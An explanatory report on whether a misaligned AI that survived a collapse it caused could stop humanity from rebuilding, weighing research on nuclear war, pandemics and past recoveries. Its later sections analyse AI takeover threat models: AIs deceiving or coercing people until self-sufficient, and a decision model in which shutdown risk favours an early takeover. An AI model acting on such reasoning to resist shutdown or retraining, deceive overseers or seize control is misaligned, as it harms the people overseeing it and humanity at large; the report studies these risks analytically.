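# Why a surviving misaligned AI could prevent the recovery that other civilizational collapses allow

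## What does recovery mean, and why might AI takeover be different?

Humanity could still have a future after a catastrophe that killed most people and wrecked most industry. Researchers who study such events therefore ask both how much would be destroyed and whether the survivors could rebuild. Many of them think that survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic could probably rebuild. Some writers on AI safety argue that losing control of the world to a hostile AI would be different, because the AI would still be there when the rebuilding began.

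If a nuclear war or an engineered virus killed all but 80 million people, about one percent of today's population, and then ran its course, the survivors would face hunger, cold, lost skills and broken supply chains. These obstacles are serious, but they wouldn't adapt to stop people from rebuilding. If an AI caused the same collapse and still controlled the remaining power stations, data centres and drones, it might attack anyone who got a generator running. If people learned to hide their generators, the AI could learn to look for them. An agent that survives the catastrophe and keeps acting against recovery is a persistent adversary.

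### Collapse, extinction and recovery

Civilizational collapse is the worldwide loss of industry, large-scale government and most of the population. Some people survive a collapse, whereas extinction leaves nobody alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a process that devastates global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. The paper is equally strict about what counts as irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilization. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, so failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove that it is permanent. Proving that requires evidence about why restoration would stay out of reach.

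Recovery is the return of a technological civilization that directs its own future. It need not bring back today's states or machines. After an AI takeover, 80 million people might regain electricity, hospitals and a growing population, but this would not count as recovery if an AI decided how far they could develop. Sienicki and Sienicki treat that outcome as a separate endpoint, permanent human disempowerment, and note that it could coexist with material prosperity.

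Recovery, in its widest sense, could come from another species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successor also has the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. On that view, recovery would remain possible even after human extinction, unless a hostile AI also prevented such a successor from emerging.

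### What counts as a takeover

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several definitions of misalignment. Some concern a system's goals and others its behaviour, but all refer to something unintended or undesirable from a human perspective. The paper also notes that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Such a system would have no obvious reason to stop people from rebuilding their cities. Calling an AI misaligned therefore does not establish that it has a motive for suppression, meaning deliberate action to find and stop attempts at rebuilding.

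AI takeover means that one or more AI systems gain control of the world that humans cannot take back by their own efforts. Here, "cannot take back" describes the balance of power when the AI takes over. The AI might later break down, change its aims or grow weaker while people grow stronger. If the definition ruled out those possibilities, it would assume that takeover is permanent. Definitions of the related term "loss of control" differ on whether control could be regained. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. It proposes grading such events by severity and by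 persistence, which is how hard it would be to interrupt the harm.

An AI can also cause a catastrophe without taking over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control through AI disruption even if no AI gains control. Suppose that AI agents brought down power grids and financial systems, set off a war, and then stopped running because they had lost power themselves. The survivors would be in the world where the cause of the collapse is gone, even though that cause was AI. The two worlds differ in whether an AI remains active after the collapse.

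### Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such events by the kind of future they lock in: extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilization; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact "but locked into a terrible form". When the *Los Angeles Review of Books* asked Ord for scenarios short of extinction, he described a catastrophe that collapses civilization and also ruins the environment. The environmental damage would be enough to prevent recovery, without anyone enforcing the collapse.

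A takeover that leaves people alive fits awkwardly into this scheme. If the AI runs a working industrial order and people live within it, the result is a dystopia in Ord's sense. If 80 million people live among ruins and the AI stops them from rebuilding, their daily life looks like an unrecoverable collapse, but a ruling power keeps them there, as in a dystopia. Ord counts both as existential catastrophes, so the choice of label matters much less than whether the situation is unrecoverable, which both labels require. If the AI's rule ended after two hundred years and people then rebuilt, neither label would apply.

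Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, including the ability to get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization. An AI could prevent recovery without incapacitating anyone, for example by letting people farm, trade and raise children as they pleased but stopping them from building chip factories. Bales cautions that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative.

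Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die in expectation, and extinction would be around 25 percent likely. Much of the case for survival is that sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight motive to spare them might be enough. The notes put the chance that such a motive exists and suffices at about 70 percent, though they describe these numbers as rough. One reader replied that the chance of AIs caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction much more likely than survival and mean that recovery would mostly depend on some later species.

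The estimate also assumes that the AIs hold effectively all power. An AI whose supply chains had collapsed might have less power, and according to the notes, less powerful AIs may have more reason to kill because people still threaten them.

### The argument, premise by premise

"Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic", an article on the introductory AI safety website AISafety.info, argues that pandemics, environmental disasters and even nuclear wars would probably leave part of civilization alive to recover. After an AI takeover, people would instead face "an adversary that, rather than striking a one-off blow, continues to optimize", meaning that the AI would keep steering the world towards its own ends.

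The article gives two reasons extinction could follow. The AI might kill people because they could threaten it, for instance by building a rival AI. Or its projects might destroy the conditions for human life, by capturing the sun's energy output, changing the atmosphere or using the Earth's surface for building materials. Any survivors would probably have a much worse future than they could have hoped for.

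The article explains clearly why AI takeover might be different, but it moves quickly past the decisive claim that permanent control is an "inherent feature" of a takeover by an AI with long-term purposes. Such purposes would give an AI a reason to keep control, but they don't show that it could. The article also assumes a hyper-advanced machine civilization in good working order, whereas an AI that had come through a collapse might have lost most of the industry that made its chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, generally hold a similar view: once someone activates such a system without having solved alignment, nobody can ever reassert control over it. That may be right about a superintelligence, but a weaker AI that won by causing a collapse is a different case.

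More careful analyses also cover this step only briefly. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out six premises, each with a probability conditional on the ones before it. The fifth, at 40 percent, is that misaligned power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth, at 95 percent, is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Separating these two claims is useful, but the fifth already includes permanence, and Carlsmith's comments on it address how far the harm would spread but not how long it would last.

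The argument can be set out so that it has to show the collapse is permanent instead of assuming it. Suppose a misaligned AI has taken control and civilization has collapsed, with some people still alive.

1. The AI survives the collapse and can keep itself running.
2. It has reason to prevent people from rebuilding.
3. It is able to find and stop their attempts.
4. Refuges, backups and re-evolution all fail against it. (A refuge is a place that keeps a group of people alive through a catastrophe, by design or by its isolation. A backup is stored knowledge, seeds, genetic material or software from which something lost could be restored. Re-evolution is the appearance, after humans are gone, of another species capable of technological civilization.)
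5. Its control lasts for as long as recovery would otherwise remain possible.

Therefore recovery never comes.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If the AI is destroyed in the collapse, survivors are no worse off than after a war. If it survives but has no reason to interfere, they may be able to rebuild around it. An AI with the motive but without enough sensors and machines would miss some settlements, and a single overlooked island with seeds and textbooks might eventually be enough for recovery. Even complete control would only delay recovery if it ended after three hundred years. Each premise therefore has to be tested separately, and this report does so in the order given.

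The probability of an argument like this falls quickly as premises are added. If each premise were 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and Carlsmith warns that such calculations can mislead in several ways. People struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the later ones as more independent than they are. That is a risk here, because an AI robust enough to run its own power supply through a global collapse is probably also better than most at finding a hidden workshop. Splitting an argument into more steps can also make the overall probability artificially low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability.

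Disproving a premise defeats this argument for permanence, but the collapse could still be permanent for other reasons. For example, an AI with no interest in suppressing anybody might prevent recovery by changing the atmosphere for its own purposes.

Another difficulty with the fifth premise is that it will always rest on a forecast, even for people living under an AI's rule. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, achieved with the help of AI, that seems highly likely to be permanent. Someone evaluating it shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was permanent, and the same is true of a takeover by an AI.

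A failed recovery is also not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that a takeover by a non-sentient AI might not be one, even if humans went extinct, if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. AISafety.info argues that this is unlikely because joy and consciousness would probably not help a misaligned AI with its projects, so any good lives it created would be a coincidence. Carlsmith's 95 percent estimate reflects a similar judgment, though Carlsmith admits to not having thought much about that premise.

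This argument assumes that a takeover has happened and doesn't address how likely one is. Sienicki and Sienicki write the existential risk from an AI-caused catastrophe as *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *Q* is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The five premises concern only *Q*, and only in cases where the AI remains in control. Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments show AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, which is a reason to think *p* is low. A reader could accept all five premises or reject several of them, whether or not they share that doubt.

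The claim that AI takeover is different also depends on how likely recovery is after other collapses. If 80 million survivors of a nuclear war would be unlikely to rebuild even without a hostile AI, then the AI could reduce their chance of recovery only slightly.

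## Why do nuclear war and pandemics usually leave recovery possible?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, calculated that a disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's population, then about 7.8 billion, would leave about 78 million people alive, more than the population of the Roman Empire. The survivors would also know about crop rotation and the mouldboard plough, which turns the soil over, and would have vast supplies left from the old civilization. Shulman concluded that such a disaster would almost certainly not kill everyone or stop the survivors from recovering technology.

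Rome shows that 78 million people are enough for a complex society. The source notes to a video on collapse by the educational channel Kurzgesagt describe Rome's specialized bankers and its long-distance trade with the East. But Rome never industrialized, and its people had working roads and ports, whereas the survivors of a global disaster might be scattered across several continents. Great Britain may be a better guide. It had only about ten million people in 1800, when its Industrial Revolution was well under way, although it could trade with the rest of the world. With 78 million survivors, a shortage of people would probably not be the main obstacle to recovery. The survivors would also need food, the skills to produce it, building materials and enough time.

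### How few people are too few?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to grow back. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilizational collapse, estimates it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Conservation biologists often use a similar rule of thumb: about 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt. Some estimates for other animals run to several thousand. These numbers are rough. Rodriguez notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and that population grew quickly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

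Rodriguez considered whether three kinds of collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. Rodriguez judged extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if a pandemic killed half of humanity and left buildings and machines intact, very unlikely if a nuclear war and nuclear winter killed 90 percent, and fairly unlikely if a war with nuclear and biological weapons killed 99.99 percent and left 800,000 people. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

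Much of this optimism comes from the number of separate groups that would all have to fail. If each of *n* groups has a probability *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is *q*ⁿ. Rodriguez applied this to 8 million survivors and gave every group a 99 percent chance of dying out:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
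|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45 percent |
| 1 million | 8 | 92 percent |

The alarming chances for the largest groups depend on assuming that a million people would almost certainly fail to keep even a few hundred of their number alive, which Rodriguez finds implausible. The assumption that the groups' fates are independent is more doubtful, because a nuclear winter would affect every group at once. Rodriguez acknowledges that any such correlation makes the true risk higher than the table suggests. The research was also quick. Rodriguez spent about an hour on whether scattered survivors would find one another, and describes the whole analysis as a first step.

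Survival is also much easier than recovery. A thousand people might keep the species going, but they could hardly run a steelworks while feeding themselves. Growing from 80 million back to 8 billion would take about 460 years at 1 percent a year, and about 4,600 years at 0.1 percent. *Population After a Catastrophe* raises the possibility that survivors might have too few children for the population to grow at all, since demographic decline could continue after a disaster and leave fewer people to reverse it. But recovery doesn't require 8 billion people, as the world had only about a billion in 1800.

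### Food after a nuclear war

Nuclear war threatens the food supply far beyond the places where bombs fall. According to the nuclear winter hypothesis, burning cities could send soot so high that rain would not wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the famine that would follow in six war scenarios. In the smallest, India and Pakistan used 100 weapons and produced 5 million tonnes of soot. In the largest, the United States and its allies fought Russia with 4,400 weapons and produced 150 million tonnes.

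In the model, calories from major crops fell by 7 percent over the first five years after the smallest war, and by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years after the largest. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food and that each would feed as many of its people as it could on a minimal ration. Under those assumptions, the bombs in the largest war killed 360 million people, and another 5.3 billion had no food by the end of the second year. That left about a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people, more than ten times as many survivors as in Shulman's calculation.

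Survivors would be spread unevenly. Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its people after the largest war Xia simulated, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both could expect many refugees. Rodriguez also expects farming to remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere. In Xia's simulations, the worst climate effects come in the first few years and most of the disruption falls within about a decade. Survivors would therefore have to get through a period of bad harvests before ordinary farming became easier again.

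Later work has mostly questioned the inputs to such models. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the research requested by the US Congress, found uncertainty at every step from the first detonation to the final effect on society, and this uncertainty accumulates. The review committee's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's largest war. The committee thought countries were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It ran no models of its own, so it offers no lower death toll to replace Xia's.

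In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that researchers largely agree the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot from a nuclear war reached the upper troposphere and stratosphere, the layers of air above most weather. They mainly disagree about how much soot would get that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected large amounts to reach these layers, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped the disagreement. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

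There is also a physical reason for doubt. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) simulated firestorms and found that a fire's heat alone doesn't lift smoke high enough to alter the climate. The plume also needs the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so a war's effect on the climate could depend partly on how moist the air was. In 1991 the Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt the Asian monsoon. It didn't disrupt the monsoon, and it stayed below about 6,100 metres and soon washed out, as the Russian journalist Andreev (2026) recounts in *Опасения подтверждаются* ("Fears are confirmed").

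Evidence from Hiroshima, however, strengthens the case for nuclear winter. The navigator of the plane that dropped the bomb wrote "cloud gone" in the flight log 97 minutes after the explosion. Researchers used that entry to calculate that the smoke rose to more than 11 kilometres, according to Hindustan Times' *'Cloud gone'* (2026). A bomb that was small by modern standards therefore started a fire that lifted smoke almost twice as high as the Kuwaiti oil fires did. But the cloud's height doesn't show how much soot it carried or how long the soot stayed up.

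Some estimates are grimmer than Xia's. Brian Toon, who worked on the 2022 study, gave a talk at Stanford University in October 2026. CISAC's announcement, *Drell Lecture 2026*, warns that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet. It compares the physical effects to those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75 percent of known species 66 million years ago, though it calls the asteroid's effects more extreme. A death toll that high could still leave tens of millions of people alive, as it would if 99 percent of the population died.

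Besides the cold, farmers and other people all over the world could face more ultraviolet radiation. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes climate models suggesting that a war between those two countries could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. Fallout would add to the deaths. Scaling down from older estimates, Rodriguez reckons that a war with today's arsenals might contaminate up to 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Billions of people could live on that land, but large areas would remain habitable.

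### Leftover supplies and lost skills

A pandemic would leave survivors in a better position than a nuclear war would. Fields, tools and power lines would still be there, and the climate would be unchanged. Shulman expects people who were immune or had avoided infection to rebuild. Rodriguez doubts that the death of half of humanity would even cause a collapse everywhere, because four billion people would remain to keep essential systems running in at least some regions.

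If those systems did fail, the survivors would have what the science writer Lewis Dartnell calls a grace period, when they could live on what was left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. Its length depends on how many people share the supplies. Rodriguez estimates that the supplies would last billions of people between several months and a year, and expects violent competition for them. A few hundred million people or fewer might live on them for a decade or more. If 800,000 people survived, food would usually spoil before they could eat it all. Petrol would go bad after about five years and diesel after about ten.

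During that time, many survivors would have to learn to farm. Hunting and gathering could support only about 10 million people worldwide, while traditional farming might support up to three billion, so a population of 80 million would depend on agriculture. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Rodriguez thinks that in the pandemic case, more than 50 million people would have the knowledge and resources to feed themselves without global infrastructure.

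Other survivors might not learn quickly. More than a hundred fit, trained and well-supplied men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there. But Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved such expeditions and found nearly all of it, or close substitutes. Using a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it, but survivors would also have matches, knives, plastic sheeting and neighbours who could teach them.

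The Nuclear Threat Initiative is a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. Its *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that food, water, power, trade and finance depend on one another so closely that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far outside the blast zones. This is a good reason to expect a small war to do more damage than its direct death toll suggests. It has less bearing on whether people could rebuild, because early recovery would depend on village farms and workshops that could run without global finance.

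### Recovery from past collapses

The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. England didn't regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century, partly because plague kept returning. But farming, trade, universities and governments continued, and Europe later industrialized.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even from the loss of 99 percent of its population. In a chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he gives Hiroshima as one example of resilience. The city quickly restored basic services and regained its population within about a decade. But it had help from the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse there would be no undamaged country to send engineers and food.

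Archaeology offers a much larger set of cases. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. It uses the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of how many people were active there, and defines a downturn as a period when this index fell significantly below what a model of steady growth predicts. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years.

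To measure recovery, the researchers compared the index at the start of a downturn (*b*), at its lowest point (*x*) and at its end (*e*):

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

The median recovery score was 0.64, where 1 means a full return to the starting level and 0 means no recovery from the low point. A population that fell from 100 to 50 and climbed back to 89 would get that score, having regained about 78 percent of its loss. But 86 percent of the downturns ended below their starting level, and another downturn often interrupted the recovery. Partial recovery over decades or centuries was therefore normal, while full recovery often took longer than a single downturn.

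Riris and colleagues also found that populations with more frequent downturns withstood them better and recovered more fully. They suggest that hard times may have spread useful knowledge and strengthened ties between communities, but their data can't confirm this. The finding offers some reassurance about repeated disasters, if they are survivable. Only about a third of the downturns cut the index by more than half, so the study contains little evidence about losses of 90 or 99 percent.

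Some famous collapses may not have happened as people often describe them. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* finds no support for a population collapse on Easter Island before Europeans arrived, although the island is a standard example of a society that destroyed its environment and then itself. The small number of radiocarbon dates makes it hard to choose between detailed explanations. In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) found that people stayed at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland through the climate swings of the last thousand years, despite poor land and bad weather.

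A single city's population is a poor measure of civilization as a whole. Rome declined in the fifth century and did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s, according to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*. But Constantinople, Persia and China carried on while Rome shrank, and people elsewhere had invented the steam engine, the telegraph and the aeroplane before Rome regained its peak population.

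The main weakness of the historical evidence is that every past collapse was local or regional, and other societies kept their knowledge and tools. Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people could develop it again, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. The record therefore gives strong grounds for expecting survivors to farm and build towns, but less reason to think they would rebuild industry.

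### Could depleted coal and ores make recovery fail?

Britain industrialized with coal that people could dig from shallow mines with simple tools. People have since mined much of the world's most accessible coal and richest ore. If survivors needed powerful machines to reach the remaining fuel, and needed fuel to build those machines, they might be stuck at the level of an advanced farming society. MacAskill sees this problem as a reason to leave easily reached coal in the ground.

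Metals are probably the smaller problem. Abandoned cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium, and melting scrap is much easier than extracting metal from poor ore. The metal would still be there after centuries, though the steel would become less useful as it rusted.

Energy is harder to replace. Large open-cast coal mines still operate in several countries, so survivors would have some coal within reach. They could also smelt iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian producers still do, and generate electricity from rivers and wind. Growing trees for charcoal takes a lot of land, but a population one percent of today's size would have plenty. With these alternatives, permanent failure seems unlikely to me on engineering grounds, but no society has gone from farming to heavy industry without fossil fuels.

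Most of the other obstacles would delay recovery without preventing it. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests for several years, until sunlight returned. Lost skills would take generations to relearn, but survivors would have books and working examples of the things they were trying to make.

Repeated disasters are more dangerous than a single one, particularly when few people remain. Rodriguez worries that all the survivors might live in one small area, such as part of Australia, where a single epidemic, drought or attack might reach everyone. A rebuilt civilization could also rebuild nuclear weapons and fight another war. Each attempt to industrialize would use up some of the remaining coal, so the fifth attempt might be harder than the first.

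### Obstacles that do not adapt

Survivors could fail many times and still recover. Suppose they had only a 5 percent chance of restoring industry in any given century. If that chance stayed the same regardless of earlier failures, the probability that they would still not have recovered after 10,000 years would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The Earth should remain habitable for far longer than 10,000 years.

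Repeated attempts help against bad luck, but they can't overcome something that makes success impossible. If there were a 10 percent chance that industry can't restart once cheap coal is gone, the chance of recovery could never exceed 90 percent, however long people kept trying. Depleted fuel is therefore a more serious objection than a decade of cold weather.

Coal seams, droughts and soot don't respond to what people do to get around them. If one village's crops fail in the cold, another can plant hardier ones without making the weather any colder. A virus is a partial exception because it evolves, sometimes in ways that get past immunity. But evolution favours strains that spread, and a virus that runs out of people to infect dies out. A virus also can't detect recovery efforts elsewhere, such as a distant town reopening its laboratory.

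Armed groups might well notice a town that had food or fuel and raid it. But they would be survivors who also needed harvests and tools, so if they took over a working power station, they would usually want to keep it running. Even if they destroyed it, people on another continent could build one without the raiders ever finding out.

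## Could an AI survive the collapse it caused?

An AI doesn't need food, but it needs electricity, cooling and working chips, and at present people provide all three. If those people died or fled, the AI might shut down, and the survivors would then have only an ordinary collapse to recover from.

### What AI runs on

Electricity would probably fail first. Human operators keep the US grid running, as a National Geographic article on a hypothetical zombie outbreak pointed out. According to The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, how long the power lasts depends on how long each plant can run unattended and how many plants can fail before the whole grid goes down. A hydroelectric dam might run for weeks without staff, but a coal plant would soon run out of fuel.

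Backup power would keep an AI's hardware running only briefly. Most telecommunications facilities have batteries that last four to eight hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022). Data centres often have generators, which typically hold enough fuel for a few days before someone has to deliver more. Cooling depends on the same power supply and often on piped water. Two-thirds of the data centres built in the US since 2022 are in areas short of water, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). Servers that lose their cooling can overheat within minutes, even if they still have electricity.

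Chips would last longer. The research group AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs, the processors that run most large AI systems, at about five to seven years. But chips would be much harder to replace than fuel. A few companies in different parts of the world dominate each step of production, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads. China refines 80 to 90 percent of the world's supply of several critical materials. A collapse that stopped international shipping would therefore stop chip production, even if every factory survived.

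An AI that had prepared could last much longer than these figures suggest. National Geographic expected a well-designed microgrid, a local network with its own solar or wind power and storage, to keep working with little human control. The AI could also run fewer copies of itself and keep the unused chips as spares. If it had 100,000 chips and used 1,000 at a time, it would have 99 spare sets, although stored electronics deteriorate too. Those 1,000 chips would need a megawatt or two of power, compared with 5 gigawatts for the largest campus the IMF describes. But a person or a robot would still have to replace the chips, clean the solar panels and repair the pumps.

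### RAND's four requirements

In 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

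Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by a combination of pathogens, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They judged deliberate heating to be a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what part an AI would play.

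To succeed in any of these scenarios, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. The last requirement arises because the initial disaster would leave survivors, and the AI would have to take further action against them. In the pandemic scenario with today's technology, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the study as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

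The same requirement applies to an AI trying to prevent recovery, since it too would have to act against scattered survivors for a long time. RAND's other findings are less reassuring about collapse. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a disaster that killed 99 percent of people would be a civilizational collapse even though it would not meet RAND's standard for extinction. An AI could cause such a collapse without meeting all four requirements.

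### Control without mass killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. Its main argument is that people who seize power seldom kill everyone to do it. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. On the Observatory's figures, only about 0.01 percent of the population had to die before the country lost control. An AI that gained control in this way could cause human extinction later, by any method and over any period.

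Rotterdam makes conquest look easier than it usually is. Dutch soldiers had already died in several days of fighting, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Britain fought on even though German bombing killed more than 40,000 people there in 1940 and 1941. But conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population, so RAND's survivor figures don't show that people would be safe from a takeover. One commenter complained that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study only extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means the study can't settle whether an AI could take permanent control.

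The Observatory's reply doesn't show that an AI could manage without people. The German occupation relied on Dutch civil servants, power workers and railway crews. When the railway workers went on strike in September 1944, Germany brought in its own crews to run military trains. An AI facing a strike at its power stations would need replacements too. Until it had them, it could wait only if people kept supplying it with power and new chips.

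RAND's requirement and the Observatory's argument are compatible, because an AI might take control long before it could survive a collapse, and then use that control to keep people working.

### Would a capable AI wait?

Self-sufficient AI could run and replace its own power supply, hardware and machines without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy themselves too. AI Impacts likewise describes killing all humans as suicide for an AI that still depends on the grid and the chip industry. Such an AI might believe it could run a chip factory, but if it killed everyone before trying, it would be risking its future on an untested skill. People would also notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its aims.

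A capable AI with long-term aims would therefore have good reason to keep people working until it could replace them. It might pay, deceive or coerce them. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Once robots could do those tasks, the AI could let civilization collapse without endangering itself.

While AI depends on people, it is less likely to cause a collapse deliberately. But a patient and competent AI that did cause one on purpose would probably survive, because it would have waited until it no longer needed people. The survivors therefore couldn't take much comfort from the fact that AI in 2026 would have failed within days.

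An AI might not need to be completely self-sufficient before causing a collapse. One reader of the AI Impacts article objected that it had overstated the difficulties by overlooking partial solutions that an AI would look for. For example, an AI could manage without a working chip factory at first if it had enough spare chips to last until it could build one, and enough robots to start the work. Fuel would also last longer once most other users of electricity were gone. An AI might accept a 10 percent chance of failing to rebuild its supply chain if it thought the chance of people shutting it down was higher.

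### Haste, error and accident

The timing argument holds only if the AI can wait without losing its chance to take over. The LessWrong post *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes an AI that expects its makers to retrain it to have different aims, or a competitor to train a stronger system. It might try to take over early, even with poor odds, because it doesn't expect a better opportunity.

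Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, put numbers on the pressure to act. In the model, an AI earns a reward *r* at each time step and values each later step slightly less, by a factor γ. People shut it down with probability *p* at each step unless it takes over, which costs it *C*. The two options are worth:

take over at once: −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ)

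never take over: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, taking over is worth 99*r* minus the cost, while never taking over is worth about 50*r*. The AI therefore gains by taking over if the cost is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. A small risk of shutdown, repeated often enough, can be a strong reason to take over.

But Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds and that the AI then runs forever without human labour. If its hardware instead failed after *n* steps because nobody was left to repair it, taking over would be worth 99*r*(1 − 0.99ⁿ) minus the cost. Even at zero cost, this would exceed 50*r* only if the hardware lasted more than about 70 steps. If each step is a month, that is nearly six years, roughly the lifetime of a GPU. An AI that expected the power to fail within a week would lose heavily by taking over.

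The model also considers only two options, acting now or never acting. Saklakov justifies this by pointing out that nothing in the model improves with time, so an AI that would gain from acting should do so immediately. But robots and automated factories may improve, which gives the AI a reason to wait if it can last that long without being replaced. An AI with a 5 percent chance of being replaced each year would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 3 percent if the yearly chance were 30 percent.

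Fear of replacement is mainly a reason for an AI to take control early, not to cause a collapse early. An AI that had already taken control could stop its makers from replacing it and then wait for better robots. The danger is greatest with an AI too weak to take control cleanly, which might use a war or a pandemic to weaken its opponents and then lose its own power supply. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an early misaligned AI that is unlikely to succeed in taking control and should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, but may still decide that no opportunity is worth the risk of getting caught.

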